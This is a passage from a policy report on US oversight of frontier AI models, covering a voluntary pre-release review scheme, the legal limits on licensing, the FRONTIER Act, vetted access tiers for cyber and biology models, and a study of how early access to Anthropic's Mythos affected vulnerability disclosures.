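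The order also sets no pass mark for the 30-day examination and no consequence for a bad result, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that alarmed the NSA. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the problems. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

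Section 3(c) then disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, calls this a legally effective ban on mandatory preclearance, though one that a president can easily repeal. The wording seems narrower. It prevents officials from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power but leaves intact their powers under other laws, such as export controls. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order.

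### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something like this process before the agencies had finished designing it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but offered it only to a small group. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

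OpenAI attributed the limited release to the government's request and its own caution. It judged that Sol did not cross its internal risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, but acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. Caution may explain why OpenAI wanted some kind of phased release, but it doesn't explain the change of plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had intended an open launch and was limiting it because the government had asked. OpenAI also publicly objected to the arrangement, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

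On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one. Neither the administration nor OpenAI identified a standard that Sol had met in the meantime.

The preview could have exposed technical faults and given defenders a short head start, but it could hardly have shown how well the safeguards would stand up to determined attackers. It was similar in size to the first phase of a drug trial, but its 20 approved customers did not resemble the criminals who might misuse a model, whereas trial volunteers resemble the patients who will later take the drug.

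### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Staff presented it to companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

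The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The public therefore knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reported that it covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) added that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework's description of covered models is broader and vaguer than the order's, which is based on cyber capability alone.

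Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This partly addresses the problem of a changing product, because the government tests nearly the same model that customers will get. But a serious flaw would then be found in the last month before launch, when the developer has already set a date and has the least time to retrain the model.

Open-weight models are outside the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts them after release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers in any case. But a check before release would be most useful for open-weight models, because they are the only kind that a developer cannot withdraw if a later test goes badly.

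Smaller laboratories complained to Fortune that rules worked out among a handful of dominant firms could entrench closed models with the government's approval. They had some reason to worry, because *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), from Axios, reported that companies not invited to the meetings still did not know what the framework contained.

In another *Scoop* (2026), Axios reported that sources said in September they still did not know how to start the process, who would review the models or which models were covered. The White House said it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and no official text had appeared by early December. Developers outside the group therefore cannot prepare for the review, and the public cannot tell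 whether a particular model has been through it.

### Whether this is licensing in fact

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in practice, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration sets the standards for new models, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release to the public, and that these steps together amount to licensing even though no single one does. OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so it could treat a request as an order. A source familiar with the discussions similarly told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

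The administration's order calls the framework voluntary and denies that it is a licensing regime. OpenAI agreed to the limited release and was able to launch broadly in less than two weeks, but that is only one case. Nobody has shown what would happen to a company that declined, and the order against Anthropic is weak evidence on that point unless Anthropic had first refused a similar request.

Just Security suggests that companies might also cooperate because the arrangement benefits them. A large developer that helps the government choose trusted partners gains some of the state's legitimacy and some protection from competitors. If that is right, Conner overstates how much the government coerces the leading companies, but smaller companies are worse off than he suggests.

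The GPT-5.6 episode had two of the five parts of a licence, permission in advance and conditions (the customer list). The order against Anthropic worked much like a third, revocation. OpenAI's release had no public standard and no known burden of proof on the company. The government therefore had most of a licensing authority's power over the release, but OpenAI lacked the main thing an applicant gets in return, a standard it can work towards and then claim to have met.

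The Center for American Progress, a liberal organisation and persistent critic of this president, takes a fairly moderate position on the government's power to restrict AI models. It accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and it wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with disclosure and access to the courts.

### What the law would allow

The order cites no statute authorising the review scheme. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without one, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. In the best-known precedent, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A voluntary programme mostly avoids this problem, because a company that has agreed to take part has few grounds to sue.

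An agency could try to license AI models under an old law, such as a general law on trade or defence production, but it would face an objection under the major questions doctrine. Courts applying this doctrine expect Congress to have spoken clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. An older case is closer to AI licensing. In the 1990s the FDA tried to regulate tobacco by treating nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices that delivered it. The Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA this power. Congress did not grant it until 2009, and AI could change greatly during a delay that long.

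Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law, but the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, official actions that stop speech before it happens. It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. The text a model produces looks more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against the chatbot company Character.AI was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

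Even if releasing a model counts as speech, some licensing could be constitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and go to court promptly if it wanted to block a film. A ten-month review like the FDA's would probably fail that test, as would a scheme that made developers prove their models safe. A 30-day review with a clear standard and a quick route to a judge would have a better chance. The burden-of-proof requirement weakens the comparison with reactors and medicines, where the applicant carries that burden.

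A scheme that the government calls voluntary can still violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission said it was only giving advice, but the Court looked at how distributors responded and found an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. A developer could make the same argument about a request like the one in June if it could show that the request was backed by a threat. But it would have to be willing to sue the government that decides who its first customers are, and OpenAI launched broadly long before a court could have ruled.

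### Bills before Congress

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." On 23 July she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other House members. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of those below it. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

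| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
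| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill would license private verifiers rather than models. A verifier would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA applies a similar test to drugs, but it can keep a drug off the market, while a verifier could only write a critical report if a model failed the test. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

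The developer chooses and hires its own verifier, much as sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities before 2008. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide some protection against this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would also lose their licences if models they had verified fell short, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, though perhaps also to list every doubt they can think of.

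One provision would let an official raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. But Pilz and colleagues found that reaching a given capability takes less computing every year, so continuing to cover dangerous models may well require a lower threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Those laws don't require licences either, so the country would lose little power to block a release, but states could no longer experiment with stricter rules.

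The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to licensing. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This requirement would amount to licensing if a bad result could keep a model off the market.

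OpenAI has moved away from that position. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. Its June 2026 proposal would instead require developers to submit new models to CAISI, the federal testing centre, for evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, notes that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The proposal is therefore weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA object within the 60 days. A government could also make the requirement ineffective without repealing it, by giving CAISI too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

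OpenAI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private assessors, an industry that barely exists. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should run the assessments itself until a healthy private market develops, and should approve any private assessors after that. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessment seems right for the next few years, but it would give more influence over releases to the same executive branch that handled GPT-5.6. This makes it more important to have a published standard and a way to challenge decisions in court.

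The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

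## Access tiers and the vetting of users

A licence allows a developer to release a model, and access tiers then determine who may use which of its abilities. Thousands of people already work under such tiers.

Attackers and defenders often send the same requests, so a filter that checks only the text must allow both or block both. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for security work that aimed to block fewer honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates across the leading models.

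One academic proposal would decide these cases by considering the user as well as the request. Only users who had verified their identity would get dual-use answers, so a model could refuse fewer honest people and help fewer dishonest ones. The proposal is a high-level design and depends entirely on how well users can be checked.

### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a hospital's six-person security team finds a suspicious program on a server and wants to analyse it with an AI model. The models Anthropic sells to the public will review the hospital's own code and sort its security alerts, but they may refuse to analyse malware. The team therefore applies to the company's verification programme for security work. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, sets out the steps.

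**Identity.** One administrator applies for the whole hospital. She gives its legal name, address and registration number, and proves her own identity with a passport or similar document and perhaps a live selfie.

**Purpose.** She describes what the team does and how it will use the model. Approval covers work on the hospital's own systems. The team would need a second approval to look after a neighbouring clinic's network as a paid service.

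The lowest tier, Defense Access, permits malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a suspected flaw is real, which is what the hospital needs. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks and exploit writing. The hospital would have to name its testing team, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as professional certificates to get this tier. A team of six with no specialist testers would probably not qualify. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on an outside testing firm to let the firm apply. Specialized Access is for people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. Every tier prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

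**Working environment.** The hospital must declare that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes its software uses to reach the model) every seven days. From 15 December it also needs a login method that resists phishing, and it can no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections. Anthropic's software enforces some of these requirements by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration for the background checks.

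Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews are running late. Two days is a long time to wait during a network intrusion, so a prudent hospital would apply before it needed the tool.

After approval, the administrator decides which colleagues get access. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. If the hospital has the cheaper Team plan, she cannot choose, and everyone on the plan, including any billing staff, gets the extra capabilities.

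Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Employees may review what the automatic monitors flag. A hospital has to consider this before it uploads files from a server that holds patient records. Anthropic is preparing to let eligible customers keep the retained data on infrastructure they control.

**Renewal and revocation.** The guide gives no expiry date for approvals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approval at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

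Even if it is well run, the hospital could also be refused access for reasons it cannot fix, such as the government it operates under. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the grounds for refusal, which include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access.

### How the existing programmes choose

Project Glasswing initially gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.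 Mythos 5.2 now costs about a third as much.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the selection by estimating that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

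Anthropic was choosing members by how much damage an attack on them would do to others, much as regulators use the Basel formula to choose banks. Members still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A single hospital would be very unlikely to qualify, but a company whose patient-record software runs in thousands of hospitals might, and all those hospitals would benefit when it repaired its code. This approach uses a small number of places efficiently, but it doesn't fix flaws in software a hospital wrote itself or a firewall it set up badly.

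Since October, Glasswing's members have been moving into Specialized Access, and they do not need new approval for current models. Anthropic, working with the US government, reviews newcomers to that tier in depth.

OpenAI's programme accepted both individuals and companies when it began. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) described the programme's identity check in April as a photo of a government document, processed by the verification company Persona. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Adults can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on several general models but not on the strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, so independent researchers still face the standard safeguards there. Red reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to models trained for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6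 Cyber, requires further approval, and programs that call it must connect from agreed internet addresses.

When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, it tested how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of the requests under ordinary access and 2 percent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Red, complied with 95 percent. The gap is so wide because Blue removed only an outer filter that screened requests, and OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to decline them. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently. The test consists of the riskiest work, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence, but it does show how much more an impostor gains from fooling the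 reviewers for Red than those for Blue.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, including defence and law enforcement bodies. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the capabilities or repurpose them. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting with American defenders on small budgets. Price is also an unofficial access tier, since approval is of little use to a hospital that cannot pay for the model.

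Access rules are stricter in biology. Individuals cannot apply on their own for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI first offered the models to business customers in the United States in April, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)). The criteria in OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, included research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety.

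GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and it uses an older model. The Research tier includes the newest model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, although their model is weaker. Vetting and monitoring partly substitute for each other here, since OpenAI watches a laboratory more closely when it has checked less about it beforehand.

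| | Project Glasswing, April to October | OpenAI's Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations Anthropic selected | Adults and organisations (Blue); organisations only (Red) | Organisations; laboratories at US universities through a separate plan |
| What reviewers look for | Harm to others from an attack; good security | Identity, intended use, value to cyber defence | Public benefit, governance, controlled access |
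| What approval opens | Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals (Blue); specialised cyber models too (Red) | Everyday research (Discovery); newest biology model (Research) |
| Position in December 2026 | Members moving to Specialized Access | Accepting applications | Accepting applications |

Neither OpenAI programme lets approved users pass their access on to customers. Anthropic allows it case by case, most readily where the customer gets a finished report or patch and never instructs the model.

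These entry rules also affect competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage, alongside talent and data. An established testing firm can enter Anthropic's Red Team tier with a single recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable defence against front companies, but they also leave a genuine start-up with weaker tools than its rivals for its first year.

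### Tiers for users and tiers for models

In all these programmes, a company sorts users and adjusts what one of its models will do for each group. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting the AI systems first. The bottom tier, for learning, would hold deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously. In the middle tier, for research and development, users would face more requirements as the systems became more capable, up to proof of identity and monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and all use would be recorded.

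An assessor would assign each system to the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it serves, or its declared purpose and safety record. Autonomy is scored from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start further agents. A moderately capable model that ran for days with authority over outside systems would move towards the top tier because of its autonomy alone. A developer could not lower its product's tier by calling it educational, because a declared purpose can only raise the tier.

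Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers. This would correct a weakness of the present programmes, in which the company that sells access also decides who gets it.

Under the proposal, ordinary users would probably lose Fable 5.2 altogether, including for translation and tax questions, because it is a frontier model by any measure. Whether that is better than Anthropic's practice of blocking only the dangerous functions depends on how often users can get around the blocks. If they rarely can, restricting access function by function harms ordinary users far less. If a determined user usually can, everyone with an account effectively has the whole model, and Toh and Jain are right to restrict the model itself.

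### The rules for dangerous pathogens

Governments have already tried vetting everyone who handles a dangerous material. In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress then extended the controls to everyone who possesses select agents, a legal category of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin.

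A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or its counterpart for animal and plant diseases. It lists its agents, the rooms where it will use them and the people who will have access, and it appoints a Responsible Official to oversee compliance. It cannot change any of this without approval, which may depend on an inspection. If the Responsible Official leaves, the laboratory can keep its agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the government has vetted, under the federal regulations (eCFR).

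The government also checks each individual. Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a laboratory may not give anyone access to an agent until officials have approved that person, based on an assessment by the Attorney General. In practice, the FBI checks the person's fingerprints and records for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts at most three years. The original rule, HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, also required security plans, training, records and inspections. Laboratories must keep an inventory of what they have in long-term storage and report any theft or loss.

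In 2024, the government denied access to 18 people and inspectors carried out 196 inspections, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). The 18 refusals could mean that the check deters dangerous people from applying or that it misses them, and the number alone doesn't show which.

A records check can miss an insider who intends to misuse a dangerous agent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove the case. In 2010 a presidential order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) told officials to designate the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse as "Tier 1" and to consider stronger protection for them. The order also warned that security rules could discourage legitimate research.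 Laboratories must now assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to Tier 1 agents, and keep assessing them afterwards.

Most of this would work for AI, and the companies have copied some of it. Rosalind's accountable person resembles a Responsible Official, and Anthropic's higher tiers admit only people on the team named in the application. But the companies have not copied the check on every individual. For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the hospital and the administrator who applies, who can then add any colleagues she chooses. Checking a passport photo also doesn't reveal a criminal record. A government could check individuals for the top tier. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations used all 25 places, there would be 5,000 people to check, which an office that already does such checks could manage, although American records contain little about people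 who have always lived abroad. Checking the staff of every organisation with Defense Access would be a far larger job, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need advanced cyber tools.

Site inspections would carry over too. An inspector could visit a testing firm with Red Team Access and verify whether it does background checks and controls its devices. Anthropic now takes the firm's word for both.

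Inventory checks do not carry over to AI output. A vial of ricin missing from a freezer should show up in the next inventory, but when a user copies an exploit out of a conversation, nothing is missing, and the copy still works after Anthropic has closed the account. Inventories were always weaker for bacteria than for toxins, because someone can take a trace too small to notice and grow more. They are weaker still for AI output, because copying it takes almost no effort.

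Logs are the nearest substitute for a laboratory's inventory. They are better in one respect, because an AI company can record everything a user asked for and received, whereas an inventory records only what the laboratory holds. But companies ordinarily keep logs for 30 days, so if a hospital discovers in March that a thief used its account in December, the records of that use will already be gone.

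### What errors in vetting cost

Any vetting process admits some malicious applicants and refuses some legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are malicious. If vetting stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and refuses 2 percent of the others, on average it admits one malicious applicant and refuses about 200 legitimate ones (2 percent of 9,990).

Vetting cut the share of malicious people from 1 in 1,000 among applicants to about 1 in 9,800 among those approved. But of the 209 people it turned away, only 9 were malicious, so a rejected applicant is still about 96 percent likely to be honest. When attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate check rejects mostly honest people, which is a strong reason to give rejected applicants an explanation and another hearing.

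The programmes offer rejected applicants only limited recourse. Anthropic invites them to reapply with better evidence. OpenAI may allow another attempt, but according to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The guide also describes a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success. The fault had presumably let some people through without a proper check, but correcting it also shut out others who had done nothing wrong.

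Could the programme simply be stricter? Suppose a tougher check stops 99 percent of malicious applicants but refuses 10 percent of legitimate ones.

| | Ordinary check | Tougher check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get in, on average | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one gets in | 65% | 10% |
| Legitimate users shut out | 200 | 999 |

The tougher check keeps out 0.9 more attackers on average but refuses about 800 more legitimate users, or 888 for each extra attacker kept out. It is worth having if one attacker would do more than 888 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

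The case for the tougher check is less clear for ordinary cyberattacks, because refusing a defender can also lead to an attack. Suppose an impostor would use the model to shut down one hospital. If more than 1 in 888 of the hospitals refused access later suffers a similar shutdown that the model would have helped to prevent, the tougher check does more harm than good. Criminals attack hospitals often enough for that to be plausible. Wrongful refusals also tend to fall on small firms, lone researchers and organisations in countries where documents are hard to verify, so they could leave a whole region more vulnerable to attack.

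Tougher checks are clearly better when a single misuse could start an epidemic. A biologist who cannot use GPT-Rosalind loses time and perhaps a discovery, but one attacker could do millions of times more harm. This supports OpenAI's decision to be stricter about biology than about software.

Even so, the tougher check leaves a 10 percent chance that at least one attacker gets in, and that chance rises as the programme grows. With 100,000 applicants, 100 of them malicious, it reaches 63 percent. Attackers can also reapply. If a fake company has a 10 percent chance of approval on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of being approved at least once in five attempts. It can also apply to another developer, so public safety depends heavily on the least careful programme.

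Monitoring users after they pass the ordinary check adds a second barrier. If it catches 90 percent of the attackers among them before they do any damage, the chance that at least one gets past both barriers falls to 10 percent. That matches the tougher check without shutting out another 800 people. The calculation assumes that vetting and monitoring fail for unrelated reasons, but they often do not. A hospital employee who turns against the hospital passes vetting because everything on the form is true, and most of that person's requests look like a colleague's normal work. Someone using a shared or stolen login benefits from the account holder's good record in the same way. Hardware keys and limits on user numbers make sharing and theft harder, but they do not stop an insider.

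When a capability could cause a catastrophe, it is safer to leave its most dangerous functions out of every tier that strangers can apply for. Anthropic already does this in part by keeping its biology safeguards in place in its cyber tiers, so an impostor who is approved as a hospital's security team still cannot use the model's full knowledge of viruses. If a safeguard fails, however, anyone with an account, vetted or not, may be able to use a function that no tier offers. If only a few dozen researchers need such a function, a developer can give them a separate model on isolated computers and vet each of them in person.

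## What happened when a few firms got a powerful model first

Giving vetted defenders a capability early makes sense only if they use the head start to repair software before attackers catch up. Project Glasswing is the best test of this so far because most disclosed software flaws are recorded in a public international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry shows the publication date, the product affected and often who found the flaw.

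*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, using records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The firms with access disclosed far more flaws and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, and attacks did not visibly increase. Mythos's contribution to these results is harder to determine.

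### The firms with access and the firms without

Thirteen firms count as having access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Simply comparing the number of disclosures from these firms before and after the launch would not isolate the effect of Mythos, because publicly available models were improving at the same time and more people were looking for flaws.

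Suppose firms with early access disclosed 20 flaws a month before the launch and 50 after it, while firms without access went from 4 to 5. Disclosures by the second group grew by a quarter without the model. At the same rate, the first group would have reached 25 a month. The estimated effect of the model is therefore 25 extra disclosures a month, which doubles the first group's total from 25 to 50. This estimate is correct only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the launch, which nobody can observe.

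Mosk's main regression has the form

log(1 + *N*) = *a* + *d* + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, *a* is a constant for that firm, *d* is a constant for that month, and "access" is 1 for a firm that had the model and 0 otherwise. The firm constants absorb lasting differences in size, and the month constants absorb whatever affected everyone. The coefficient *β* is the extra growth at the firms with access.

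The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, observed from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing. Its terms also exclude Russian firms, but the nine in the study had only 10 recorded flaws in total over that period, and adding them barely changes the results.

A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but the comparison has to stop at the end of May because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added on 2 June, and any of the 26 could have been among them. Oracle, for example, disclosed an average of 67 flaws a month in April and May and 719 a month from June to September, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had Mythos by then.

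### Disclosures and repairs

Measured against the Chinese firms, *β* is 0.784, which means the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures (*e*^0.784 ≈ 2.2). Each had averaged 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more. The uncertainty is large because the group has only 13 firms. A test designed for so few firms gives a range from 1.4 to 3.4 times as many disclosures.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports.

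Google and Microsoft accounted for most of the increase in raw numbers. Google's monthly count of flaws rose from 70 before the launch to 671 in the summer, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's ended up about where it started. The estimate does not depend on either company, however, and is still a doubling without Google.

The clearest sign that the model helped is the rise in published flaws found by the firms' own security teams, from about 4 per firm each month before the launch to 32 after it. But individuals with no stated employer also tripled their reports on these firms' products, from 11 to 33, even though independent researchers did not have Mythos. Better public models or greater interest in these firms' code may explain that part of the rise. Mosk's estimate of a doubling includes these reports, so it probably overstates the effect of Mythos.

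Many of these individuals were newcomers. Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who already had at least one credited flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Such researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. It seems they moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos, which benefits the companies that write it. But the shift is small in absolute terms. Researchers who had worked mostly on Glasswing products reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun in 2025.

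Repair times did not get longer. Mosk measured them using flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when each fix comes out. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The distributors who package Linux for users also kept up, shipping fixes in a median of one day. But both measures include only flaws that the software maker had already disclosed. If a company found 500 flaws and had fixed 50 by October, the other 450 would not appear, so repairs could look fast while the number of unfixed flaws grew.

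### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. To see how often attackers then used published flaws, Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws known to have been used in real attacks, one from a US government agency and one from a security company.

| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Change against Chinese firms | Change against 26 large firms |
|---|---|---|
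| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |

Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell from 1.4 percent to about 0.5 percent because the firms disclosed more flaws in total, so the fall is not evidence of a large gain in safety.

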